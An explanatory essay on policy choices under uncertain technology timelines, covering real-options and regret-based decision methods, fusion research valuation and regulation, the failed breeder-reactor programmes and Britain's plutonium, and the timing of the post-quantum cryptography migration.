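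In Pindyck's models, greater uncertainty always means a longer delay before acting. The harm from each unit of pollution rises and falls unpredictably over time, and the government can adopt a costly policy whenever it likes. Uncertainty raises the level of harm that justifies the policy. If the interest rate is 4 per cent and the harm has no trend but fluctuates by about 20 per cent a year, Pindyck's formula implies that the government should wait until the harm is twice as large as an ordinary calculation would require.

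Delay is the better choice in these models because adopting the policy commits society to its cost permanently, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. The government also learns continuously by watching the harm change. Pindyck acknowledges that treating every cost as unrecoverable may be extreme.

The result does not apply to a technology that could cause great harm as soon as it arrives. In the protection example, the loss of 200 comes all at once, and the government learns nothing from a quiet year, so a short delay can be the worse choice. Pindyck's models are better suited to harms that build up gradually and visibly, such as slow changes in the job market.

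Whether to act now depends on how much of a measure people can undo. Adopting inspections and reporting rules gives up little option value because a government can end them later, although firms will not recover what they spent on compliance. The case for acting early is strong when a measure is easy to reverse and the harm it is meant to prevent is permanent, while waiting is better when the measure is hard to reverse and the harm is easy to repair. When both are irreversible, the decision depends on their size and on how soon useful information will arrive. Pindyck notes that a government can often begin with a policy of limited scope.

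### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for information is less attractive if the technology becomes harder to control in the meantime. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980. While a technology is young, society can still change its course but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with his proposals for dealing with it.

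Collingridge argued that society should favour technologies whose mistakes it can find quickly and correct cheaply, since he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He thought it should also keep several options open, continue to monitor established technologies, and prefer low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. It should be wary of technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle.

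Energy planners can also make self-fulfilling forecasts, a pattern Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Planners who fear a shortage assume high demand and build large power stations. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which seems to prove the planners right. Efficiency and small-scale generation look riskier than they are because nobody has tested a future with lower demand.

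Flexibility usually reduces efficiency. Many small units may cost more per unit of output than one large one, and whether the extra is worth paying depends on how likely a mistake is. In the example, the redesign that saves half the power plant's income after fusion arrives is worth 40, but it is worth nothing if fusion never arrives.

The advice is hardest to follow when a technology works only at large scale. ITER has every feature that Collingridge distrusted, but its designers had no proven way to reach the same gain in a small machine. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in decisions about it, but did not explain how to identify them in advance or give them influence over more powerful groups.

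### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The calculations so far need a hazard rate and an estimate of the loss. Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on either, so they need another way to compare measures. One way is to ask how much they would regret each measure if a particular future came about.

The next table gives invented total costs for three approaches to a risky technology. Each figure includes the spending and the harm that still occurs. The regret, in brackets, is how much that cost exceeds the lowest cost in the same column.

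| Approach | Early arrival | Late arrival | Never | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme now | 30 (0) | 30 (15) | 30 (30) | 30 |
| Small core now, expand later | 50 (20) | 20 (5) | 10 (10) | 20 |
| Wait | 100 (70) | 15 (0) | 0 (0) | 70 |

The small core is not the cheapest approach in any column, but its largest regret is smaller than any other's, so a planner who wants to limit regret would choose it. One who cares only about the worst possible cost would choose the full programme, which never costs more than 30.

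People who disagree about probabilities can still support the same measure. Suppose they agree that late arrival and no arrival are equally likely, but disagree about the chance of early arrival. On the table's figures, the small core has the lowest expected cost as long as that chance is between 13 and 43 per cent, so someone who puts it at 15 per cent and someone who puts it at 40 per cent can both support the small core.

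Choosing the smallest regret has a serious flaw, however, because the result can depend on options that nobody wants. For example, a complete ban might have a total cost of 5 if arrival would have been early and 90 otherwise. Its largest regret is 90, so no one who follows the rule would pick it. But adding it to the list lowers the best possible cost of early arrival from 30 to 5, which raises the small core's largest regret to 45. The full programme's largest regret stays at 30, so the planner should now switch to it, although neither approach has changed. An official could exploit this by adding extreme proposals to steer the choice.

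### Robust decision making

Three rows and three columns are too few for most real decisions. Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, is a way to test plans against many more futures. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025), one of its developers, argues that the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. The method aims for better decisions instead. It usually goes through five steps:

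1. The participants agree on what to include in the analysis: their goals, the measures available, the facts they are unsure of, and a model that connects them.
2. Analysts run each plan through the model in hundreds or thousands of futures, with different combinations of the uncertain facts.
3. They look for the futures in which a plan fails, and for the conditions that those futures have in common.
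4. The participants compare how the plans perform under those conditions and what each one sacrifices elsewhere.
5. They revise the most promising plan to deal with its weaknesses, and the analysts test it again.

The plan to wait for a sign before starting the protective measure is a simple test case. Analysts can vary the loss and the reliability of the sign, and they will find that the plan fails when the loss and the chance of a missing sign are both high. With a loss of 200, waiting becomes the worse choice once more than one arrival in eight comes without the sign. With a loss of 50, it becomes the worse choice only when more than about two in three do. The participants can then debate whether the sign would be visible, which is easier to investigate than the year of arrival. They might also add a second sign and run the test again.

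Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, thinks decision theorists can learn from the attention that methods such as robust decision making give to listing the options and possible outcomes. Standard decision theory deals more with how to choose from a given list than with how to draw one up. Drawing up the list is also a weak point of robust decision making, because ten thousand runs of a model will not reveal a danger that everyone left out of it, and the large number may make the analysis look more complete than it is.

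The method often recommends "robust satisficing", which means choosing a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures rather than one that does best in the most likely future. Philosophers have questioned this standard, and Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss two objections in *Tough enough?*.

Judging a plan robust because it succeeds in most of the futures tested may rely on hidden probabilities. Success in 9,000 of 10,000 futures is a reason to choose a plan only if the failures are not much more likely than the successes, and under deep uncertainty nobody is supposed to know that. The count also depends on how analysts build the set of futures. If they include twice as many in which the technology arrives late, a plan that suits late arrival will look more robust.

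The other objection is that "acceptable" may be too low a standard. If the participants in the earlier example accept any cost up to 50, both the full programme and the small core pass in every future, and the standard gives no reason to prefer either. If they accept only 40, the small core fails. The result therefore depends on the limit, which needs its own justification. A critic could say that planners should look for the best plan and count robustness as one of several merits.

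Mogensen and Thorstad also examine arguments for satisficing, including some from voting theory. An election can favour the candidate most voters find acceptable over the favourite of the largest group, and a planner might similarly favour a policy that is acceptable in most possible futures. This analogy makes satisficing easier to defend, but someone still has to decide which futures to count.

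These objections weaken the case for the third step, the search for failures, less. An official who learns that a plan fails only when the technology arrives early and without warning can use that knowledge under any rule for choosing between plans, including one that relies on probabilities.

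## What should energy policy do while fusion's date is unknown?

A government can fund fusion research generously and still leave fusion out of its electricity plans. Research budgets, safety rules and supply plans are separate decisions, and misjudging when fusion will arrive affects each differently. If fusion is late, the benefits of research are delayed and a safety rule goes unused for a while, but a country that was counting on fusion runs short of power.

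### What is fusion research worth?

Fusion research gives a country the option of building fusion plants later. Bednyagin and Gnansounou, in *Real Options Valuation of Fusion Energy R&D Programme*, put a value on that option for the international programme, starting from 2009. Their main assumptions were:

- Work at ITER and a materials test facility takes 22 years and has a 90 per cent chance of success.
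- A demonstration plant takes another 20 years and has an 80 per cent chance of success, so commercial plants start up from 2051 if both stages work.
- Fusion electricity sells for about €75 per megawatt-hour, while the cost of producing it falls from about €65 in the 2050s to €43 in the 2090s.
- Costs and revenues after 2100 do not count.

In one estimate, fusion plants would earn €324 billion and cost €203 billion to build and run, after discounting to 2009 and allowing for the chance of failure. Research and demonstration would cost another €36 billion, leaving a net value of €85 billion.

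They then put the same figures into the Black–Scholes formula, which traders use to price stock options. When the owner will almost certainly use the option, the formula reduces to

option value = revenues − costs × e^(−*rT*)

Here *r* is a risk-free interest rate of 2.25 per cent and *T* is the 42 years until the first commercial plant. The result is 324 − 203 × 0.39, or about €245 billion.

Bednyagin and Gnansounou also valued a faster programme that builds two or more demonstration plants of different designs at once. The faster programme costs €4 billion a year during the demonstration stage instead of €2.3 billion. In their main case, it shortens that stage from 20 years to 15 and raises its chance of success to 85 per cent. Total spending before discounting rises by about €15 billion, and the option value rises by €58 billion.

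The €245 billion option value is too high because the formula discounts the cost of the plants twice. Their €203 billion cost is already a 2009 value, as the sum 324 − 203 − 36 = 85 confirms, but the formula discounts it again, to €79 billion. Without this mistake, the option is worth about €129 billion. Nearly all of that is the plants' ordinary expected profit, and only about €8 billion comes from the freedom not to build them. Bednyagin and Gnansounou also add the €245 billion to the €85 billion to reach a total of €330 billion, which counts the profit twice. A corrected total, after subtracting the cost of the research, is about €93 billion.

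After the correction, the faster programme is still worth about €37 billion more than the slower one, before subtracting its extra cost. But this depends on how much time the extra spending saves. In the least favourable case considered, it saves one year and adds one percentage point to the chance of success. The original estimate of the gain in that case was €11 billion, close to the extra cost. The corrected gain is about €6.5 billion, which probably would not cover that cost. Fusion's history is little help in choosing between these cases, because no government has ever paid for the fast version of a programme.

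### How much depends on the date?

Used mechanically, the formula makes late fusion look better than early fusion. If the wait is 60 years instead of 42 and nothing else changes, the option value rises from €245 billion to about €271 billion, because the formula discounts the costs for longer but leaves the revenues unchanged. The ordinary calculation of costs and revenues is a better guide. Bednyagin and Gnansounou did this calculation for three scenarios, without allowing for failure.

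| Scenario | Net value at 2% interest (€ billion) | At 4% | At 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | −122 | −50 | −27 |
| Intermediate | 562 | 95 | 3 |
| Optimistic | 2,692 | 559 | 110 |

All three scenarios start commercial deployment in 2051, so the table does not show the effect of a later date, but their central figures allow a rough estimate. World fusion output averages 90 terawatt-hours a year in the 2050s and 5,382 in the 2090s, so about 70 per cent of the plants' discounted profit comes after 2080. If the whole schedule slipped by ten years and profit was still counted only to 2100, the discounted profit would fall by about 60 per cent. After allowing for the chance of failure, it would barely cover the €36 billion for research and demonstration. With a twenty-year delay, it would cover little more than a third of that sum.

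The cut-off in 2100 exaggerates the damage, since plants would keep earning after that. If profit were counted over as many years as in the original schedule, a ten-year delay would cost about a third of it. Some of this delay has already happened. Bednyagin and Gnansounou expected the ITER stage to end around 2030, but ITER now plans to begin deuterium–tritium operation in 2039.

The electricity price matters even more. At €50 per megawatt-hour, the bottom of their range, the discounted profit falls by about 90 per cent. They based the range on the cost of new coal and gas plants, which they expected fusion to compete with in 2050. If cheaper renewable power sets the price by then, fusion could fail to repay the cost of its research even if it works on schedule.

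These results justify a research programme that governments can review and stop, but they are a poor basis for choosing its exact size. A government that pays for one stage at a time risks much less than €36 billion before it learns whether the next stage is worth funding.

### Benefits that do not wait for a power plant

Fusion research could bring some benefits even if it does not lead to fusion power. Companies that make magnets or vacuum equipment for an experiment may learn to make better products for other customers. Bednyagin and Gnansounou (2012), in *Estimating spillover benefits of large R&D projects*, put such spillovers at nearly 20 per cent of the fusion programme's total social and economic value. They counted new knowledge, new products with wider markets, and stronger research, manufacturing and marketing skills.

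Spillovers are also a reason for public funding. A company cannot keep all the benefits of its research, so it invests less than would be best for society (Bednyagin, 2010, *Socio-Economic Assessment of Fusion Energy Research, Development, Demonstration and Deployment Programme*).

This partly helps a planner who has no confidence in any fusion date, but the other 80 per cent still depends on fusion plants, and the estimate is a share of a very uncertain total. Research on batteries or geothermal drilling would also have spillovers. To prefer fusion on these grounds, a government would need evidence that fusion research has larger spillovers than other research at the same price.

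### The American roadmap of 2026

On 9 June 2026 the United States adopted a new target for fusion but did not promise the money to reach it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* describes a national strategy to support pilot plants and commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s. More than 800 scientists and engineers contributed to the roadmap.

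Official American dates for a fusion pilot plant have moved earlier in the past few years. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2020 the Department of Energy's advisory committee recommended preparing for a pilot plant by the 2040s. A year later the National Academies thought one could run between 2035 and 2040 if the department and private companies invested urgently.

The main federal fusion programme received $806 million for fiscal 2026, of which about 21 per cent goes to ITER. Marshall (2026) reports in *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* that the administration's budget for fiscal 2027 proposes to cut fusion by roughly $40 million, or about 5 per cent. The department says that its support for the roadmap's timeline depends on future appropriations and partnerships, and that it is not committing to any level of funding.

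The new date has no budget attached, unlike ERDA's 1976 dates. If the mid-2030s pass without a fusion plant, supporters will be able to blame the budget again, and critics will find it harder to check that claim.

The work in the roadmap is easier to defend than its date. It includes testing structural materials, processing tritium, and developing the blanket, the layer around the plasma that captures heat and produces new fuel. Any plant that burns deuterium and tritium will need this work, whether it opens in 2035 or 2060. The work also has a long lead time, and the department has put off such work before, when it halted its materials facility in the 1980s.

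The experience of the department's own laboratory at Princeton gives reason to be cautious about the mid-2030s. Its upgraded spherical tokamak, a compact fusion device, ran for ten weeks in 2016 before a magnet coil failed. Early in 2026, with repairs 94 per cent complete, the laboratory hoped to restart the device that summer. It still aimed to design a pilot plant by 2031 and operate one by 2035.

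### Paying for results

The US Department of Energy can fund fusion companies without accepting their predicted dates. In its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program, each company negotiates scientific, technical and commercial goals with the department, which pays only after verifying that the company has met them. Several companies had completed early milestones by January 2025.

Suppose a company promises to test a magnet in 2027 and succeeds in 2030. Under a milestone agreement, the government pays the agreed amount three years late, and if the magnet never works, the company and its investors bear the loss. The government might have paid the engineers' salaries throughout the delay under an ordinary research contract.

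Milestones also have drawbacks. A company has to spend its own money first, so the method favours companies with rich investors. Officials may choose goals that are easy to verify over ones that matter more. No company has much reason to build a materials laboratory that all its rivals need, so governments still have to pay for shared facilities in advance. In 2025 the department announced $241 million in more conventional fusion research awards, about five times the milestone programme's initial $46 million.

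### Britain and Japan

Britain is taking a more direct route by backing a prototype power station called STEP, at the site of a former coal plant in West Burton, Nottinghamshire. The government wants STEP, which will also be a spherical tokamak, to deliver electricity by 2040. In June 2025 ministers pledged £2.5 billion for fusion over five years. That funding ends long before 2040, so a later government can review the results before it pays for most of the construction.

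Japan's government revised its fusion strategy in the same month. It now aims to demonstrate electricity from fusion in the 2030s instead of the middle of the century.

Britain has the latest target date of the three countries, but it also has a site and several years of funding. The American government has not chosen a site because it expects companies to build the plants. This costs taxpayers less if the companies fail, but it means that meeting the national target depends on private investors.

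### Why write rules before there is a plant?

The United States at first put off writing rules for fusion. In 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission claimed authority over commercial fusion but told its staff not to spend much on rules until deployment became more predictable. The commissioners had not defined "more predictable", so no particular event would have ended the wait. Congress ended it in 2019 by requiring rules for advanced reactors, including fusion, by 31 December 2027 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines*, 2026).

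The commission's staff offered three options in January 2023:

- Regulate fusion plants like fission reactors.
- Regulate them like hospitals, factories and laboratories that use radioactive materials.
- Start with the rules for radioactive materials, and move more hazardous designs to the reactor rules.

According to the Clean Air Task Force's *Fusion Energy Regulation in the United States* (2026), the staff preferred the mixed approach because it would match the rules to each design's hazards. In April 2023 the commissioners instead chose the materials rules for all designs now in development, and Congress wrote that choice into law in 2024. The choice gives developers more certainty about whether their plants will count as reactors.

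The technical argument is that a fusion plant cannot have a runaway chain reaction. If something goes wrong, the plasma cools and the reaction stops by itself. The structure stays radioactive, but the commission does not expect it to need emergency cooling. The main hazards are radiation during operation, activated metal and dust, and tritium, a radioactive gas that can escape.

Companies have told the commission to expect 5 to 10 million curies of tritium at a typical plant, or roughly half a kilogram to a kilogram. That is 250 to 500 times the threshold of 20,000 curies, about two grams, above which a site must either show that no accident would expose a person outside the site to more than 1 rem of radiation or prepare an emergency plan.

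The review is also narrower than the one for a fission reactor. Regulators look mainly at whether the operator has adequate equipment, training and controls, and do not independently confirm the whole design. They can add conditions to any licence. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Fusion Framework* supports this approach as the most sensible for the near term, but calls it "foundational, not final".

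The commission's rule applies to "near-term" machines, which it usefully defines by their hazards instead of by a date. For example, a near-term machine contains no material that can sustain a fission chain reaction, and it shuts down without intervention. If a company proposes a much more dangerous machine, the staff must go back to the commissioners.

Writing the rule early costs little. The commission estimates that implementing it will cost $858,000 and bring $2.24 million in benefits, mainly from clearer requirements for applicants. If fusion never arrives, the country will have wasted about a million dollars. Starting after the first plant opened could have been more expensive, because the work is slow. The commissioners asked for options in 2020, and the final rule is due in 2027.

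Even this timetable has slipped. Nuclear Engineering International reported an earlier plan to publish the proposal in May 2025 and the final rule in October 2026, but the proposal appeared in February 2026, and the public could comment until 27 May. In its report to Congress, *All Planned NRC Rulemaking Activities Related to Fusion Machines* (2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission promises to finish by the legal deadline of December 2027.

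The lack of a final federal rule has not stopped companies, because forty states license radioactive materials themselves. In June 2026 Tennessee became the first to adopt its own framework for fusion machines (World Nuclear News, *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations*, 2026). On 31 August the state announced a licence for Type One Energy, which plans a prototype and then a 400-megawatt power plant. The company expects the plant to be fully running by 2034 (Nuclear Newswire, *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy*, 2026). States may have to revise their own rules once the federal rule is complete.

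The commission has tied its later rules to specific events. It plans to issue new guidance within a year of the first commercial machine starting up, which it thinks could happen as early as 2028. Once that machine has worked, the commission will start writing a rule that lets it approve a standard design once for use at many sites. It is also monitoring a list of industry milestones and has decided in advance how to respond to each. If fusion is late, these rules will come later too, and the commission will not have to guess what mass-produced plants look like.

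Britain acted sooner, when its Energy Act 2023 exempted fusion plants from the nuclear site licences that fission plants need and left them to the environmental and workplace safety regulators. Ministers gave reasons similar to the American ones: fusion is much less hazardous than fission, and developers need to know the rules before they design a plant.

Both countries have accepted the risk that early rules turn out too lax. Regulators can tighten the rules later, but owners of finished plants will resist expensive changes, which is the problem Collingridge described. Choosing rules by hazard reduces the risk, provided regulators learn about new hazards before a company builds many plants of the same kind.

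### Can climate plans count on fusion?

Many governments aim to reach net-zero carbon emissions by about 2050, and fusion will probably arrive too late to help much. In Bednyagin and Gnansounou's central case, the first commercial plants open just after that date. Their combined output in the 2050s is about half of the 176 terawatt-hours that American data centres used in 2023.

Fusion companies expect to move much faster, but one early plant would supply little electricity. A plant the size of Type One's, running 80 per cent of the time, would produce about 2.8 terawatt-hours a year. About 63 such plants would be needed to power the data centres that used 4.4 per cent of American electricity. If the first opened in 2034, the industry would have to add about four a year to reach that number by 2050.

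The fusion programme takes this objection seriously. EUROfusion's *Socio Economic Studies* lists "Will fusion come too late in a world moving towards renewables?" among the questions for its researchers. EUROfusion, the European research consortium, maintains that a steady source of carbon-free power will help to fight climate change and strengthen sustainable energy systems.

That argument is stronger for the second half of the century. Electricity demand will keep growing after 2050, and old wind farms and reactors will need replacing. Bednyagin and Gnansounou cite studies in which fusion supplies up to 30 per cent of the world's electricity in 2100 if governments strictly limit carbon dioxide. In one of these studies, the figure falls to 20 per cent if tritium is scarce at first. But such studies assume a cost for fusion plants and calculate how many the world would build, so they are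 not evidence that engineers will achieve that cost.

If countries meet their 2050 targets, fusion will mostly replace other clean power, so it will cut emissions very little. Its value will then depend on whether it is cheaper, steadier or easier to site than the alternatives. If countries miss their targets, fusion could replace coal and gas, which would cut emissions much more. Fusion research is therefore partly insurance against the failure of other climate policies, but it does not justify neglecting them.

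Some critics fear that governments will cut or postpone other measures because they expect fusion, but there is little evidence that this happens. Confirming it would require finding a government that had done so for that reason. Takeda's finding that many Japanese people expect fusion electricity within ten years does not show that anyone has given up on solar panels as a result.

Fusion has not taken enough public money to hold back other energy sources much. Bednyagin and Gnansounou estimate that the rich countries of the OECD had spent no more than €50 billion on civilian fusion by about 2009, after more than half a century of research. They also report that funding for all energy research had fallen by about half over three decades. American fusion budgets fell steeply during much of that period, so fusion was not growing at the expense of other energy research. Hopes of fusion could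 still have weakened political support for other measures, but budget figures don't measure that effect.

A grid planner can leave fusion out of the forecast for now and add it once it meets an agreed condition, which could be that a fusion plant has sold electricity for a full year at a known cost. Planners would still have time to adjust, because further fusion plants would take years to build. Meanwhile, some preparations are useful whether or not fusion works. Type One's site in Tennessee and STEP's in Nottinghamshire both belonged to coal plants, and if fusion fails there, another kind of power station could use the land and grid connection.

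## What happened with breeder reactors and quantum computers?

From the 1960s, several governments stockpiled plutonium to fuel the fleets of fast breeder reactors they expected. They never built the fleets, and Britain is still working out how to dispose of its plutonium. Governments are now preparing for large quantum computers, which would break much of the encryption that protects the internet, although they don't know when anyone will build one.

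### Why planners expected breeder reactors

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that keeps an ordinary reactor running. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it decays into plutonium-239, which can also fuel a reactor. A breeder reactor makes more plutonium this way than it burns. Its core is usually more than 20 per cent plutonium, and a surrounding blanket of uranium-238 catches neutrons that leak out.

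The reactor is called "fast" because it runs on fast neutrons. A fast neutron that splits a plutonium nucleus releases more new neutrons than a slow one, which leaves more for breeding. Water would slow the neutrons, so designers cooled the core with liquid sodium instead.

In principle, a breeder can extract about a hundred times as much energy from a kilogram of uranium. This looked essential when planners expected the number of reactors to double every decade. Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010), in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, a history for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, list four assumptions behind the programmes:

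- Uranium is scarce, and the best deposits would soon run out.
- Breeders would quickly become as cheap as ordinary reactors.
- They could be as safe and reliable.
- Governments could manage the risk that someone would use the plutonium for weapons.

The history's overview concludes that all four were wrong. The panel's members are arms-control experts, so they had reasons to dislike plutonium, and the Russian contributor rejected the overview's pessimism about breeders' future. But the overview's case on cost is strong. By 2010 the world had about a tenth of the nuclear capacity that planners had projected in the early 1970s, and prospectors kept finding uranium. At $130 a kilogram, uranium adds 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, about 5 per cent of the total for a new ordinary reactor. Even on optimistic assumptions, a breeder's higher construction cost adds 1.3 cents. Uranium would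 have to cost more than $550 a kilogram for the fuel saving to cover that, and for most of the period since 1970 it had cost less than $50.

Sodium also burns in air and reacts violently with water. Over its lifetime, France's Superphénix, the only commercial-sized breeder, generated less than 7 per cent of the electricity it could have. Russia's BN-600 did much better, but only because its operators kept it running through 14 sodium fires in 17 years. India showed the weapons risk in 1974, when it used the first plutonium from its breeder programme in a nuclear explosion.

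### Britain's forecasts

In 1971 Britain's Atomic Energy Authority estimated that in thirty years nuclear power would supply three-quarters of the country's electricity, and that breeder reactors would generate more than half of the nuclear share. Its chairman expected the first large commercial breeder to produce power by about 1980. The authority was still building a prototype at Dounreay in Scotland. The prototype started up in 1974, developed leaks in its steam generators, and produced 9.9 per cent of its potential output over its first ten years.

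By 1984 the authority assumed that commercial breeders would begin in about 2015, so the expected date had slipped by roughly 35 years in 13 years. American fusion planners could blame Congress for their missed dates, but British breeder engineers had steady funding of between £85 million and £120 million a year, adjusted for inflation, for two decades from 1962.

The Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations in England and Wales and was the likely buyer of breeder reactors, had doubts early on. In 1974 one of its physicists told a conference that introducing breeders as fast as possible would save at most 5 per cent of the cost of a nuclear system, assuming they cost no more to build than other reactors. The board later offered a site for a large breeder but would not pay for the plant.

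In 1976 a royal commission chaired by the physicist Brian Flowers recommended delaying the first commercial breeder. Ministers never approved one, which saved an estimated £2 billion in construction costs. In 1988 the government cut annual breeder funding from £105 million to £10 million. By then the programme had cost more than £2.4 billion.

### Britain's plutonium

Britain kept producing fuel for the commercial reactor while ministers reviewed whether to build it. Spent fuel from an ordinary reactor contains about 1 per cent plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate. Cochran and colleagues explain that officials thought only a plutonium shortage was likely to hold back a breeder fleet, so they reserved for it all the civil plutonium separated from British fuel. In the late 1970s, supplying breeders was also a key reason for a large new reprocessing plant at Windscale, now Sellafield.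 Reprocessing continued long after the breeder programme ended.

At the end of 2023 Britain held 140.9 tonnes of separated plutonium, including 24.1 tonnes that belonged to other countries, according to IPFM's *United Kingdom plans to immobilize civilian plutonium* (2025). In 2011 the government had provisionally decided to turn the plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel for ordinary reactors, but it remained open to other proposals (World Nuclear News, *UK opts for disposal of plutonium inventory*).

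On 24 January 2025 ministers chose disposal instead. They said that storing the plutonium indefinitely would leave future generations to manage the security and proliferation risks (Hansard's *Written Statements* (2025)). When a member of the House of Lords asked why the country would not use or sell it, the department replied that it had considered reuse, and that the material in its current form was "a significant and costly burden" (Parallel Parliament's *Sellafield* (2025)).

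Britain paid to extract this plutonium for use as fuel. It will now pay to lock the plutonium into a ceramic and eventually bury it, a plan explained in a later answer in Parallel Parliament's *Plutonium* (2025). UK Parliament's *Plutonium Disposition Strategy* (2025) describes several decades of design, construction and operation. Until then, the authorities have to repack the plutonium and keep it in new stores at Sellafield. Britain has not yet found a site for the underground repository, according to The Engineer's *Sellafield plutonium set for immobilisation*.

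### What a quantum computer would break

Public-key encryption lets two computers with no previous contact agree on a secret key over an open line. One common method, RSA, works because a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but cannot easily recover them from the product. Anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to do this quickly. It turns factoring into the problem of finding where a sequence starts to repeat. To factor 15, for example:

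1. Take the powers of 7 and divide each by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four again, so the sequence repeats every four steps.
2. Halve the four and raise 7 to that power, which gives 49.
3. Take the numbers on either side, 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with 15 is 5. These are the factors of 15.

Some starting numbers fail, but a few attempts are usually enough. A real RSA key typically uses a product more than 600 digits long, and an ordinary computer could never get far enough along the sequence to find where it repeats. A quantum computer can work on a combination of an enormous number of powers at once. Interference then cancels most possible results and leaves ones that reveal the length of the cycle. A related method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other common kind.

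A spy can record an encrypted conversation today, including the exchange that set up its key, and store the recording until a quantum computer can recover the key. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, gives this risk as one of its reasons for acting now.

Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are less urgent because a forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery. But a device that someone installs in 2028 and never updates could accept forged software in 2040.

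### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace vulnerable encryption before the machine exists, and earlier still if their secrets have to last. The condition for being too late uses three lengths of time, all counted from today:

- *x* is the number of years a secret must last.
- *y* is the number of years the migration to new encryption takes.
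- *z* is the number of years until the machine exists.

If the organisation starts migrating now, it sends its last message under the old encryption in year *y*. That message must stay secret until year *x* + *y*. A spy who has recorded it can read it from year *z*. Some secrets will therefore come out too early if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 25 years, needs eight years to migrate to new encryption, and faces a quantum computer that can break its current encryption in 15 years. The secrecy period and the migration add up to 33 years, 18 more than the hospital has. If spies have been recording its traffic all along, they will be able to read 18 years of messages too early, those from the past ten years and the next eight. Starting today would limit the damage but not prevent it. For a shop with the same migration time whose payment details matter for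 only one year, the total is nine years, so it could wait six years before starting.

Nobody knows *z*, but the inequality still works with probabilities. The chance of being too late is the chance that the machine arrives within *x* + *y* years. According to *What is the Mosca-theorem?* by the security company Utimaco, Mosca estimated in April 2015 that a quantum computer had a one in seven chance of breaking some fundamental public-key encryption by 2026 and a one in two chance by 2031. By his estimate, an organisation whose *x* + *y* was 16 years in 2015 had an even chance of being too late.

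Mosca thought it more likely than not that no such machine would exist by 2026, and none is known to exist. If nothing else has changed, this absence lowers the estimate for 2031 from 50 per cent to about 42 per cent.

The next table shows how an earlier deadline reduces the chance that the machine arrives while the last message sent under the old encryption still has to be secret. The calculation assumes a hazard rate of 5 per cent a year from mid-2026.

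| How long secrets must last | Migration ends in 2030 | Migration ends in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 42% |
| 10 years | 52% | 63% |
| 30 years | 83% | 87% |

Finishing the upgrade five years earlier greatly improves the odds that short-lived secrets stay safe. It barely changes the odds for 30-year secrets, though spies would have five fewer years of vulnerable messages to collect. An agency with 30-year secrets should protect them first instead of waiting for its turn in a general upgrade.

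### The official deadlines

American, British and European authorities have all set dates for the migration to quantum-resistant encryption, also known as post-quantum cryptography.

| | Planning | Most important systems | Remaining systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, civilian agencies | 2026–27 | End of 2030 for agreeing keys, end of 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| Britain | By 2028 | 2028–31 | 2035 |
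| European Union | By end of 2026 | By end of 2030 | 2035, where practically feasible |

The British dates come from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and the European ones from a roadmap by the NIS Cooperation Group (2025), which brings together the member states' cybersecurity authorities. Slides from April on the website of the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), show the same years.

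Only the American dates moved in 2026. The June order brought forward the deadlines for the most important civilian systems and directed officials to propose a rule that would bind government contractors from the end of 2030. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the order moved the deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030. But the budget office's instructions, issued two days after the order, still give agencies until 2035 for their remaining systems (Vought, 2026, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Military and intelligence systems have separate rules, under which new purchases must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027. Google's own target is 2029.

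The estimate behind the American deadlines is vague. Vought writes only that progress "may yield" a code-breaking machine "in the coming decade". The deadlines depend at least as much on how long the switch will take, because agencies have to find out where they use encryption, try out replacements and wait for suppliers. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* says there are "no quick fixes" if encryption fails before a replacement is ready.

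### What does it cost to move early?

According to the NCSC's *Next steps in preparing for post-quantum cryptography*, people with ordinary browsers and phones should get the change in a software update they may not notice. Organisations that run their own systems have more to do, because the new algorithms cannot always directly replace the old ones. Vought warns that the larger signatures of one new standard, ML-DSA, can strain bandwidth. Agencies also have to replace or retire equipment that can't run the new algorithms.

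Much of this cost depends on timing. Vought tells agencies to build the change into the software updates, cloud moves and hardware replacements they have already planned. If a machine is due for replacement in 2029, switching then adds little cost as long as its successor supports the new encryption, while replacing it in 2027 would waste two years of its life. The later deadline for less important systems lets more equipment wear out before it has to be replaced.

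If nobody ever builds a large quantum computer, governments will have spent this money on a threat that never came. They will still have an inventory of their encryption and systems that let them change it more easily, which would help if the encryption were broken in some other way.

### What if the replacement fails?

A more serious objection is that an early mover may choose an algorithm that turns out to be weak. The new algorithms rely on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard even for quantum computers, but nobody has proved this. Several use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

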